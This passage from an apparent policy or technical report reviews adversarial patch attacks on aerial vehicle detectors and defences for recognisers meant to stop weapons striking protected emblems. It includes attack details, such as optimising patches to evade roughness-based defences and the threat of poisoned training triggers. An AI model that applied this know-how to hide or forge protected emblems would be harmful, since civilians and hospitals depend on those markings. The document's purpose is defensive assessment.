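*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest success. The researchers printed patches for three real cars and filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. They ran YOLOv3, a 2018 version of the YOLO detector, on the video. The attacker had nearly every advantage, because the researchers had full access to the detector (a white-box attack) and had designed the patches on photographs of the same street and car park where they tested them.

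They measured the effect on objectness, the detector's score for whether a box contains any object at all. A car and a camera outdoors never return to exactly the same positions, so the researchers compared averages instead of matching pictures:

**objectness score ratio = average score in frames with the patch ÷ average score in frames without it**

A ratio of 1 means that the patch did nothing. If a car's score averages 0.9 without a patch and 0.3 with one, the ratio is 0.33, and a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would usually miss the car.

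In the street, patches on the cars cut the detector's scores to between 0.197 and 0.343 of their normal values, low enough to hide most cars at that threshold. The car park results varied much more, with ratios of 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 for the three cars. At 0.746, a car that normally scored 0.9 would still score about 0.67, and the detector would find it. One white car, parked in the sun, had a ratio of 0.285 in the street and 0.746 in the car park. The height, scene and patch all differed between the two tests, so it's hard to say which of them mattered.

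In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used the same method, again with full knowledge of a YOLOv3 detector. Their table of results for printed patches repeats the numbers from Du and colleagues, whom it cites, so it is not a second trial. They added a digital comparison of patch layouts in the street scene. They measured the layouts by average objectness reduction rate, which is the share of its original objectness score that each car loses, averaged over all the cars. For example, a car whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 has a reduction of 67%.

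In digital tests, a layout that altered the car's surroundings worked best, with an average reduction of 85.51%, against 72.59% for one on the car itself. When printed, the patches on the car worked better, with ratios of 0.197 to 0.343, against 0.429 and 0.748 for the layout in the surroundings (a lower ratio means a stronger attack). Woo and Lee suggest that a pattern around a car depends on lining up exactly with it, while a pattern on the car moves with the car. They did not test this explanation, but the reversal shows that anyone hardening a recogniser may need to prepare for a different attack from the one that works best digitally.

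Neither measure counts how often the detector actually missed a car. A patch can take a third off the average score and hide nothing.

### Comparing a patch with an ordinary decal

Anything stuck to a car covers part of it, which may lower the detector's score whatever the pattern. Researchers can account for this with a size-matched control, in which they repeat the test with an ordinary pattern of the same size and measure how much more the designed patch lowers the score.

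In Du and colleagues' digital tests, random patterns on the cars lowered the detector's objectness scores by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, compared with 71% and 88% for the designed patches. They did not test printed random patterns, so an unknown part of the printed patches' effect may come from simply covering the car.

Woo and Lee's own digital results support the same conclusion. They also report mean average precision, a standard score that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises it for false detections. The detector scored 56.22% on untouched pictures, 20.01% with a random pattern on each car and 5.98% with the designed patch, so the random pattern accounts for about 36 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee conclude that the designed patterns were the main cause of the drop, but these scores suggest otherwise.

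A patch's design can matter far more than this. In an earlier digital study, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues pasted patches onto aircraft in aerial and satellite images and ran YOLOv2, an older version of the same detector. With patches of random noise, average precision was 94.0% for a small patch and 52.3% for a large one. With designed patches of the same sizes, it fell to 37.8% and 5.6%. The researchers expected printed patches to have a similar effect but had not yet tested them on a real aircraft.

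The most careful use of controls is also the most recent. In September 2026, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested patches on vehicles in a computer-generated city. They required each patch to fit on a real vehicle and to rely only on detail that a camera could still resolve from the air. They counted only the vehicles that a model had found in the clean picture, and calculated:

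**net attack success = share of vehicles lost with the patch − share lost with an ordinary decal of the same size**

One of the two patches compared used only colours measured from a real printer. The other, shown in the table, did slightly better against all four detectors in the main run.

| Detector | Vehicles lost with the patch | Vehicles lost with an ordinary decal | Net attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
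| RetinaNet | 5.3% | 3.4% | 1.9 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 points |
| FCOS | 6.8% | 4.9% | 1.9 points |
| YOLOv8n | 6.3% | 3.7% | 2.6 points |

The attack's net success rate did not exceed 2.6 percentage points on any detector. With the patch in real printer colours, the highest rate was 1.8 points. The success rate against FCOS was 6.8% before subtracting the control, but less than a third of that was due to the patch's design.

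The same patches did more harm to segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Net success was between about 1 and 18 points on most of these models and nearly 60 on one, although that one had found only 27% of the vehicles to begin with. A recogniser built on segmentation might therefore be easier to fool than one that uses a detector.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the patch in real printer colours and took 24 pairs of photographs of two toy cars, each pair showing a car with and without the patch. In 21 of these pairs, the toy looked as large as a real car would from the simulated altitudes. The detector found the car in both photographs of all 21 pairs.

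After 21 failures in a row, the patch's true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p* and the pairs are independent, the chance of 21 straight failures is (1 − *p*)²¹, which drops to 5% when *p* is 0.133. In simulation, with the camera looking almost straight down, the success rate was 12.1%. A patch that worked as well in print would still fail 21 times in a row about 7% of the time.

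The trial found no sign that the attack transfers to print, but it was too small to rule transfer out. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a 12.1% rate from zero would take around 100 pairs. They also warn against applying the 13.3% limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

The other three pairs came from closer than the simulated altitudes. Two were usable, and the patch worked in one. Two pairs are too few to estimate a success rate, though the result fits the evidence that patches work better at close range.

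### A Jeep in the desert

The most negative result comes from researchers at RAND and Georgetown University. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a drone to film a Jeep driving around a property in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage and found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

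On screen, one of their patches had cut mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02 against the detector version that did best on ordinary pictures, while a random pattern of the same size made no difference. But average recall, which reflects how many real objects the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The patch mostly filled the picture with false detections and left the real vehicle detectable, whereas hiding an ambulance would require making the detector miss it.

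The researchers checked whether they had made a mistake. The printed patches produced false detections in close-up phone pictures, so printing had not ruined them. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. The researchers suspected that the problem was scale. In one test image, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect.

The printed patches were also much smaller than the digital ones. One digital patch would have covered a square about 48 metres across on the ground. Its printed version was about 40 times smaller in each direction, which made the attack much weaker than the one that had worked on screen.

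Hartnett and colleagues also handicapped the attacker by mostly not averaging over many views when designing their patches, as they acknowledge. This averaging, shown in the formula in the previous section, helps a patch keep working as distance and angle change. They varied the size while designing one patch, but it worked no better. Du and colleagues, who had more success, varied size, rotation and lighting throughout.

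*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a later RAND report, appears to describe the same trial but is less absolute. In its account, the patches did distract the detectors until the drone rose above roughly 100 feet (30 metres). In its example, the software drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. That may not help an attacker much, since a recogniser that drew two boxes on an ambulance might still block the strike.

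### Why the results differ

Distance probably explains a good deal, because a higher camera records fewer pixels per metre of ground and the fine detail of a patch blurs away. Shrestha and colleagues measured this in simulation with a segmentation model. With the camera pointing almost straight down, the patch succeeded against 69.1% of vehicles from 19 to 30 metres, but only 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres. Success also varied with viewing angle, falling across all altitudes from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. These rates come from only three vehicles. The four detectors showed no clear pattern with angle, perhaps because the patch had little effect on them at any angle.

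Distance can't be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues had some success at 60 metres. Their patches only had to work in one place, which is much easier than working on every vehicle, from every altitude and in every position, as each of Shrestha and colleagues' patches had to. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate patch for each of 24 pictures, the segmentation model missed the vehicle every time, even with the limits on printing. A single printable patch for all vehicles succeeded in only 10 of the 24.

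Nobody can know in advance exactly what picture a missile will take, so the separate patches show only what is possible in principle. But an attacker can study a fixed site beforehand, as Du and colleagues studied their street, so a hospital may be more exposed in this respect than an ambulance that keeps moving.

Realistic limits on colour, detail and appearance also weaken a patch. In a matched comparison on one segmentation model, these limits cut the success rate of Shrestha and colleagues' patch attack from 4.2% to 0.1%.

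An attacker's knowledge of the target model may matter less than one would expect. In digital tests by Zhang and colleagues, a white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the model, reduced a small image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the model's design still reduced it to 18%. However, those attacks altered whole images, and printed patches may transfer less easily between models. Du and colleagues cite evidence that patches designed for YOLOv2 work poorly on YOLOv3.

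The strongest results come from YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, but the age of these detectors may not be the reason. In Shrestha and colleagues' trial of four detectors, newer models did not appear to resist patches better. Faster R-CNN, which dates from 2015, was about as hard to fool as the much newer YOLOv8n.

Some of the disagreement is only about how to measure an attack's success. If a patch lowered the detector's score for a car from 0.9 to 0.6, Du and colleagues would report a fall of a third, as would Woo and Lee, but Shrestha and colleagues would report a failed attack because the detector still found the car.

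### Other sensors, newer models and emblems

None of these printed trials used an infrared camera, although many weapons do. For radar, Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation in which they added the echoes of simple metal reflectors to radar images of military vehicles. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%, then recovered to 56% after they retrained it on images that included reflectors. Using reflectors is an old technique that involves no machine learning. The researchers expected that large enough reflectors could hide a scene completely, but did not test this.

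Models that take instructions in words are also vulnerable. The previous section described misleading signs that worked against a real robotic vehicle controlled by a vision-language model. Shrestha and colleagues tested a simpler related model, CLIPSeg, which marks the part of a picture that a short text describes. When they asked it for "a car", an ordinary decal made it miss 32.6% of the vehicles it had found before, and the stronger patch raised this to 56.2%. A developer with few pictures of emblems might build a recogniser by asking such a model for "a red cross", and these figures suggest that harmless markings could confuse it even without an attack.

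It is unclear how results for vehicles would carry over to emblems. A red cross is a bold, simple shape that may still be readable at a distance where the fine detail of a patch has blurred. But an emblem is much smaller than its vehicle, so even a modest patch would be large relative to it. A recogniser might also identify an ambulance by its shape, in which case the attacker would have to hide the vehicle as well as the cross.

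Most of the trials with printed patches tested only whether the patches could hide vehicles from a detector, and none tested whether they could make a detector report a red cross where there was none. A useful trial would place printed patches near real emblems, with ordinary posters of the same size as controls. It would count false vetoes as well as misses, and record whether the recogniser vetoed at any point during a whole approach.

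### How serious is the threat?

Du and colleagues call physical attacks on aerial detectors "a realistic threat", but Hartnett and colleagues think the danger "may be overstated". Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

Much of RAND's case rests on how large a patch would have to be. Zhang and colleagues considered surveillance from as far as 250 kilometres away, and estimated that a patch would need to be at least the size of a football field. A weapon with a recogniser, however, flies towards its target and eventually comes within the range where patches have worked, though it may not spend long there. A missile travelling at 200 metres a second covers the last 60 metres in 0.3 seconds, and a veto that late may not matter. A drone at 20 metres a second takes three seconds, so patches are probably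 a greater danger to recognisers on slow drones. Even on a drone, a patch would fail if the recogniser had already detected the emblem from further away and its veto stayed on.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that video gives a detector many chances. At 30 frames a second, even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This is reassuring for an hour of surveillance, but less so for a three-second strike. Successive frames also look alike, so the detector's misses will probably come in long runs.

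Their other main argument is that simpler methods exist. An army can hide a truck under a camouflage net without knowing anything about the enemy's software. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that hacking the AI part of a system is often more practical than using an adversarial example, if the attacker can get in. Most attacks on a recogniser don't need adversarial examples either, since paint or a sheet is usually enough. The exception is when the attacker needs people to see the emblem while the software misses it.

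A patch that hides an object from a detector can itself be conspicuous. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) made 24 patches to hide vehicles in drone images and trained a second detector to find the patches. On average, the patches were 24% easier to detect than the vehicles. Two patches mostly went undetected, apparently because they looked unlike those in the training set. The test was digital, but it suggests that someone who hid a clinic's emblem this way would risk leaving visible evidence of the attack.

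RAND's reassuring conclusion does not cover false vetoes, where a recogniser mistakes a military target for a protected object, because Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide objects and left decoys to future work. For missed protections, where a recogniser fails to identify a protected object, the trials suggest that a printed patch could work but is unreliable, and that an attacker would have little way of knowing beforehand whether it would succeed. That uncertainty would deter someone trying to save a tank more than someone trying to get a hospital bombed, who loses little if the patch fails and can try again.

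## How can the recognition model itself be hardened?

Developers can make a detector much harder to fool with a patch, but most defences address only one of a recogniser's two errors. The main tests measure whether a defence stops an attacker from hiding an object, which would make a recogniser miss a protected object. Fewer tests measure whether a defence stops an attacker from creating a false emblem, and some defences probably make false emblems easier to create. The tests also used everyday objects such as pedestrians and motorbikes, so the defences could work better or worse for emblems.

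### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked pictures. The software takes a labelled training picture and searches for the change that makes the model most wrong. It then adjusts the model towards the right label for the altered picture, and moves on to the next one. In symbols, training looks for the solution to:

**min over θ of { average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ] }**

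- *x* is a training picture and *y* is its correct label.
- δ is the attacker's change to the picture, within a stated limit. A common limit is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount.
- *f*_θ is the model, and θ stands for the numbers inside it that training adjusts.
- *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is.
- "Max" is the attacker's search for the worst change, and "min" is the developer's search for the model that does best against it.

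The attacker's search makes training slow. If the search has ten steps, each about as long as an ordinary training step, training takes roughly eleven times as long. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks such models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the listed models with ordinary ones. The leader on ImageNet, a collection of pictures of 1,000 kinds of object, labels 78.80% of untouched pictures correctly and 62.12% of attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller pictures of ten kinds of object, the leader scores 93.6% and 75.28%. Both models date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard.

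Adversarial training lowers accuracy on untouched pictures. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that the hardened models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than ordinary models with the same architecture. But better training can improve accuracy on both untouched and attacked pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new measurements of two hardened models with the same architecture, Swin-B. One labelled 75.3% of untouched pictures and 38.8% of attacked ones correctly, and the other 79.1% and 53.1%.

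A rough calculation shows when hardening is worth the accuracy it loses on untouched pictures. Suppose it lowers accuracy on those by 8.5 points and raises accuracy on attacked pictures from zero to 62%. Hardening then improves overall accuracy only if attackers interfere with more than about 12% of the pictures. If they interfere with fewer, the hardened model would protect fewer people than the ordinary one.

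The leaderboard also tests the wrong kind of attack for this purpose. On ImageNet, the attacker may change every pixel, but only by up to 4 steps on a brightness scale of 255, whereas a printed patch changes a small area by any amount. Developers can train on patches instead, but the model may then resist only the patches it was trained on. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Ad-YOLO, a defence whose developers improved the patches and the defence in turn. Ad-YOLO raised average precision for finding pedestrians from 30.7 to 63.1 out of 100 across many attacks, but scored only 8.2 against a T-shirt pattern that was not in its training data.

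A developer training a recogniser this way would need patches that make the model detect an emblem where there is none, as well as patches that hide real emblems. If the only patches in the training data were ones that hide emblems, the model might learn to report an emblem wherever it detected something like a patch.

### Finding and removing a patch

Other defences search the picture for a region that looks like a patch, blank it out or repair it, and pass the result to an ordinary detector. They find the region in different ways. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and smooths them. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a model trained to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. NutNet uses a model of what ordinary pictures look like to find regions that do not fit.

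Zheng and colleagues compared 11 patch defences on 11 detectors, using 94,000 pictures and 94 patches. They designed each patch with full knowledge of the detector but not of the defence. The table gives three of the results for attacks that hide pedestrians. "Worst case" is the lowest score on any detector against any of the attacks.

| Defence | Average precision | Worst case | Time per picture |
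|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | – |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 44 milliseconds |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 seconds |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 71 milliseconds |

NutNet more than doubled the average score and added little processing time. PAD scored almost as well but took 30 seconds to process a single picture, in which time a drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel 600 metres.

Despite these averages, the defences sometimes made detection worse. Under attack, YOLOv7's score fell slightly, from 65.1 with no defence to 63.7 with NutNet. In trials with printed patches, PAD often mistook people for patches and removed them too. This could be a serious problem for recognising protected objects, because a red cross, like a patch, is a bold, compact pattern that stands out from its surroundings. If a defence removed the cross as a suspected patch, the recogniser would miss a protected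 object even without an attack.

The trials with printed patches are encouraging, but they took place at very short range. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 kinds of patch with a phone from up to 9 metres away, and defences that had done well in digital tests generally did well here too, except PAD. In the digital tests, natural-looking patches were harder to remove. Against one such type, the detector scored 73.5 with or without SAC. These patches were also much weaker attacks, so there was less damage to repair.

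More varied training data helped a lot. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own collection, its score against a clothing pattern outside that collection rose from 4.2 to 71.3.

### Attackers who know the defence

All these scores for patch removal come from patches designed to beat an undefended detector. An adversary who learned that a recogniser used SAC would design patches to beat SAC as well. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and a defence that has not been tested against one may fail once an attacker studies it.

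SAC is a documented failure. When Zheng and colleagues tested it with adaptive attacks, the patches easily got past it. LGS was also easier to bypass than some of its rivals, and the reason is simple. It finds patches by their roughness, so the attacker can design a smooth one. In the earlier minimisation, the attacker looked for a pattern *p* with a low detection score. The attacker now looks for a pattern that makes this total small:

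**detection score + μ · roughness of *p***

The number μ sets how much weight the attacker gives to smoothness. A large μ lets the patch escape LGS but may weaken its effect on the detector, in which case LGS still has some value. Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, use the same trade-off. They look for properties that a patch seems to need to work, such as unusually strong activity inside the model, so a patch that evades them also loses much of its effect.

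PAD held up better than most. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the large and complex model inside it, which makes it hard for an attacker to calculate how to improve a patch. The result is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because another attacker may find a better way to do the calculation.

RobustBench welcomes adaptive tests from outside researchers, particularly where AutoAttack's results suggest that a model's score is too high. It does not require them, because each must be designed for a particular defence and takes a lot of time. A weapons buyer could require them, and could pay a separate team for each new attempt.

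DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which released open-source tools for testing defences and Apricot, a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. Zheng and colleagues count 1,011 photographs and 60 kinds of patch in Apricot. Because the collection is fixed, researchers can use it to compare defences fairly, but not to test a new defence against patches designed to beat it. DARPA's later SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems to assess them, which is closer to the testing a recogniser would need.

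### Double masking on six pixels

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. The proof also covers adaptive attacks within that limit, so the defender doesn't have to predict which methods an attacker will use.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends image classifiers against adversarial patches. It covers part of the image with a blank mask, runs the classifier, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. If the mask is large enough and the positions are close enough together, at least one position must cover the whole patch. It is hard to tell which one, because the patch's location is unknown.

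Take a picture with only six pixels in a row, which the classifier correctly labels "cross". The attacker may replace any two neighbouring pixels. For *n* pixels, a patch of up to *p* pixels and a budget of *k* masks, the spacing *s* and the mask width *m* are:

***s* = (*n* − *p* + 1) ÷ *k*, rounded up**
***m* = *p* + *s* − 1**

With *n* = 6, *p* = 2 and *k* = 5, the spacing is 1 and each mask is 2 pixels wide. Now suppose that the attacker puts a patch on pixels 3 and 4. The classifier might give these labels:

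| Pixels under the mask | Patch pixels still visible | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | "plain" |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | "plain" |
| 3 and 4 | none | "cross" |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | "flag" |
| 5 and 6 | 3 and 4 | "plain" |

A majority vote would give the wrong answer, "plain". PatchCleanser instead checks every mask whose label disagrees with the majority. It leaves that mask in place and adds each of the five masks in turn.

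With pixels 3 and 4 covered, the whole patch is hidden, and it stays hidden when another mask is added. All five labels agree on "cross", so PatchCleanser accepts it. With pixels 4 and 5 covered, part of the patch is still visible and the label is "flag". But one of the added masks covers pixels 3 and 4, which hides the rest of the patch and changes the label to "cross". Because the labels disagree, PatchCleanser rejects "flag".

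This works against any pattern on any two neighbouring pixels, as long as the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. A wrong label can never be unanimous, because one of the masks always covers the patch and restores the right label. If the right label is in the minority, it becomes unanimous when the mask that covers the patch is paired with each of the others. If it is in the majority, PatchCleanser rejects the other labels and keeps it.

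To certify a test picture, a developer therefore tries all the pairs of masks on its clean version and checks the labels, without simulating an attack. Using only three masks would save time, but each would have to be 3 pixels wide, and two could cover the whole picture. Certification would then fail because the classifier would have nothing to label.

On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues used 36 masks against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Accuracy on untouched pictures was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended classifier. Of the test pictures, 62.1% passed certification. Each picture took 672 milliseconds. A faster version took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of the pictures.

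These percentages have important limits. In a smaller test, the method certified 63.2% of pictures against one patch covering 2% of the picture, but only 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. The proof no longer holds if the attacker uses a larger patch than the developer planned for. The 62.1% is also a share of labelled test pictures. A weapon in flight has no correct label for what it sees, so it cannot determine whether the proof covers the picture it is processing.

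### ObjectSeeker

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, adapted masking to detectors, which most recognisers use. Their method certifies that a patch cannot hide an object, and it works as follows:

1. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it makes two copies, with the part on one side of the line blank in each. This gives 120 masked pictures.
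2. It runs an ordinary detector on the original and on all the masked pictures.
3. It discards a box from a masked picture if more than 60% of it lies inside a box with the same label from the original picture, because the two probably show the same object.
4. It merges similar boxes among those that remain, and adds them to the boxes from the original.

Suppose a patch to the left of an ambulance stops the detector from finding it. In some of the masked pictures, the left side is blank and the ambulance is still visible. The detector finds the ambulance in those pictures, and the method keeps the new box because the original picture has no matching one. Unlike PatchCleanser, the method does not need to know the patch's size or shape in advance.

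The proof has to allow for an attacker who creates misleading boxes so that the method discards the good one. Xiang and colleagues therefore calculate how much of the object the final boxes must still cover:

**guaranteed share = (0.6 × area of the masked box − area of it outside the object) ÷ area of the object**

If the object has an area of 100 and the detector finds a box of 60 entirely inside it, the guaranteed share is 0.6 × 60 ÷ 100, or 36%. In their main tests, Xiang and colleagues accepted any share above zero. That threshold is lenient if the goal is to draw accurate boxes, but it may suit a recogniser, which could veto an attack after finding only part of an ambulance.

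They tested the method on VOC, a standard collection of pictures of 20 kinds of object, with a patch covering 1% of the picture. They set the detector to find 80% of the objects in untouched pictures. With the stronger of their two detectors, they could prove for 68.0% of all the objects that no such patch could hide the object from far away. The figure was 55.2% for patches close to the object and only 22.5% for patches that could lie on it. On COCO, a harder collection, the figure for patches that could lie on the object was 11.7%.

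The proof is therefore strongest against a poster on the ground near a hospital and weakest against a sticker on an ambulance. On VOC pictures without an attack, the defence lowered average precision only slightly, from 93.9% to 92.6%. It needs much more computing, however, because it runs the detector 121 times for each picture. Xiang and colleagues reached 40 milliseconds per picture with eight graphics processors and other shortcuts, but that may be too much hardware for a small drone. Covering every combination of two patches would raise the number of masked pictures from 120 to more than 7,000.

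A defence without a proof can still do better in practice than one with a proof. Against one strong patch attack on YOLOv3, Zheng and colleagues measured an average precision of 32.2 with no defence, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. The patch was not designed to beat NutNet, though, and one that was could lower its score. However, no patch within the limit can hide an object that ObjectSeeker certifies.

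### Why the two errors need different guarantees

A proof that nobody can hide a real emblem says nothing about whether someone can create a false one. Let *S* be the highest emblem score that the recogniser gives anywhere in a picture, and let *t* be its confidence threshold. The two guarantees are:

- **No hiding:** when a real emblem is present, *S* stays at or above *t* for every allowed patch.
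- **No forging:** when no emblem is present, *S* stays below *t* for every allowed patch.

Suppose the worst patch lowers the score of a real cross to 0.35, and another patch raises the score of a bare truck to 0.60. A threshold of 0.3 accepts both as protected, and a threshold of 0.7 rejects both. No threshold prevents both hiding and forging, because the truck scores higher than the cross. The developer has to improve the model until the patched cross scores higher than the patched truck.

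ObjectSeeker offers only the guarantee against hiding. It keeps a new box even if only one of the 120 masked pictures produced it, which gives a forger many more chances. Xiang and colleagues limit ordinary false detections by requiring higher confidence for detections in the masked pictures. Lowering that threshold let them certify more objects but also caused more false detections.

Double masking has the opposite problem if a developer applies it to a whole scene. A van may have only one red cross, small enough to fit under a single mask. When a mask covers the cross, the classifier outputs "van", and it still outputs "van" wherever the software adds a second mask. Because these outputs agree, PatchCleanser accepts "van" and discards the genuine emblem as if it were a patch. The method is safer on a close crop of the emblem, where the emblem is much larger than any mask.

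More fundamentally, a guarantee against forging is difficult because these proofs cover any pattern the attacker could put inside the patch, including a perfect picture of a red cross. A recogniser that no patch of a certain size could trigger would therefore have to ignore a real red cross of the same size on the same vehicle. To keep this guarantee and still be useful, it would have to rely on something larger than the patch, such as several emblems or the shape of the whole vehicle. Hardening the model can stop strange patterns from passing as emblems, but it cannot stop a painted copy from doing so.

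### Warnings about unfamiliar pictures

A separate program could also compare each new picture with the recogniser's training data. If the picture was too different, or out of distribution, the program would raise an alarm instead of letting the recogniser give an unreliable answer.

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, a paper from the AISTATS machine-learning conference, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested a narrower version of this that raises an alarm when a picture contains a patch. They used an existing vision model to turn each picture into a list of numbers describing its contents, then trained a simple classifier to separate the lists for clean pictures from those for pictures with a patch. They used 4,000 clean pictures and ten patches, placing each patch on 4,000 other pictures.

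The classifiers' best average accuracy on patches used in training was 99.3% for COCO pictures and 99.0% for ImageNet pictures. With new patches, the best averages were 79.9% and 76.9%, and adding artificial camera noise lowered these by another 5 to 6 points. The classifiers that were most accurate on familiar patches lost the most accuracy on new ones, and Kumar and Agarwal warn that the high scores "can provide a false sense of security". They did not report an adaptive attack, which would probably lower the scores further.

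They also found that noise and patches together worsened detectors' performance more than patches alone. YOLOv8's mean average precision fell from 36.7 on clean pictures to 33.4 with a patch and 15.9 with a patch and noise. They give no figure for noise without a patch, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the combination.

An accuracy of about 80% would be too low for a weapon that stopped at every alarm. If the program wrongly raised an alarm for 20% of clean pictures, it would stop about 198 of the 990 lawful attacks in the earlier example, while the recogniser itself would wrongly veto about 20. Better systems still raise some false alarms. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence that warns of hidden objects, raised them for 1.4% to 5.2% of clean pictures.

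Warnings also force the designer to choose whether the weapon should stop or carry on, as with a jammed or blinded sensor. A weapon that stops after every warning is easy to trick into stopping, and one that carries on gains nothing from the warning. Xiang and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier defence, Minority Reports, because it can detect a patch but not recover the right label, so an attacker can force it to withhold an answer every time. Warnings are more useful when there is time to pass the picture to a person.

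### Checking several frames

A weapon's camera takes many frames during an approach, and the recogniser can compare them. For example, it might veto an attack only if it finds an emblem in at least three of ten frames, which would remove most brief mistakes. If each frame had an independent 2% chance of a false detection, about 18% of approaches would have at least one, but fewer than 0.1% would have three or more. A clear emblem that the recogniser found in 90% of frames would almost always trigger the veto.

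Under attack, requiring three detections before a veto reduces false vetoes but also prevents some correct ones. The earlier patch, which created a false emblem in 10% of frames, caused a false veto in about 65% of approaches when a single detection triggered a veto that stays on. Requiring three detections cuts this to about 7%. But when a patch hides a real emblem in 90% of frames, the same requirement also cuts the chance of a correct veto from 65% to 7%.

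Neighbouring frames look alike, so these figures exaggerate the effect of both rules. Frames from different angles would give more independent evidence, and in Zheng and colleagues' trials with printed patches, defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight on. But a weapon that flies directly at its target may keep nearly the same angle throughout. The recogniser could also check that an emblem stays in the same place on the same vehicle. That might expose a flickering false detection, but a painted emblem would pass the check.

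Both certified methods are slow enough that their developers suggest running them on only some frames. At 672 milliseconds per picture, PatchCleanser could finish four checks while a drone covered its last 60 metres at 20 metres a second. A missile travelling ten times as fast would cover that distance in 0.3 seconds, before the first check finished. The faster version could finish three checks in those 0.3 seconds, though a weapon's processor might be slower than the one used in the tests.

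### Protecting the training data

None of these defences would reliably stop someone who had planted a hidden trigger during training. Masking might remove a small trigger from a picture, but PatchCleanser's proof requires the classifier to be right on masked clean pictures, and it offers no help if the attacker has taught the classifier a wrong answer for an ordinary object. Devitt and colleagues propose four rules for the development of recognisers:

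- **Protect the data from tampering.** This applies to the pictures and to the labels on their objects. A developer could record a digital fingerprint of every file, so that any later change would be obvious. A fingerprint does not reveal whether a picture was already poisoned when it arrived.
- **Do not start from weights that come from unverified data.** Weights are the numbers a model has learned. Developers often begin with a published model and train it further, which saves time and pictures, but any hidden trigger may survive the extra training. The rule is costly for recognisers because pictures of emblems in war are scarce, so the developer would have to check the data behind the published model or build a new one.
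- **Deliver all the training data with the system.** The buyer can then search it for suspicious pictures and wrong labels, and can rebuild the model. A trigger that looks like an ordinary object would still be hard to find among millions of pictures.
- **Make the training reproducible.** The buyer should be able to run the same algorithm on the same data and get the same model. To get an exact match, the developer would also have to record the random choices made during training, and probably the software and hardware.

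If training is reproducible, a buyer could detect that someone had replaced the finished model with an altered one, because retraining would produce a different model. This would not reveal poisoned data, because retraining on the same data would produce the same poisoned model. The rules therefore depend on each other and on an independent check of the data before the developer locks it.

The same records could help catch a user who wanted the veto to fail. After a strike on a hospital, investigators could compare the model in the remaining weapons with a rebuilt copy. They would also need a protected record of the confidence threshold and the list of expected emblems, the two settings a user could have changed.

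## Do extra sensors, location records and human checks help?

A second source of evidence can make up for a camera's mistakes, but only if it tends to fail at different times. The designer also has to decide what happens when the two disagree. If either one can stop an attack, it is easier to pass off a military target as protected, but if both must agree to stop it, it is easier to trick the weapon into attacking something that really is protected. The same problem arises when the second source is a list of hospitals or a human reviewer.

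### Adding a radio channel

A visible-light camera picks up the colour and shape of an emblem, but needs light and clear air. An infrared camera works at night because it records heat, though a red cross may be no warmer than the paint around it. Radar works through cloud and most smoke and can show the outline of a building or vehicle, but not its markings. A radio receiver works without a view of the site, but only if the site has a working transmitter.

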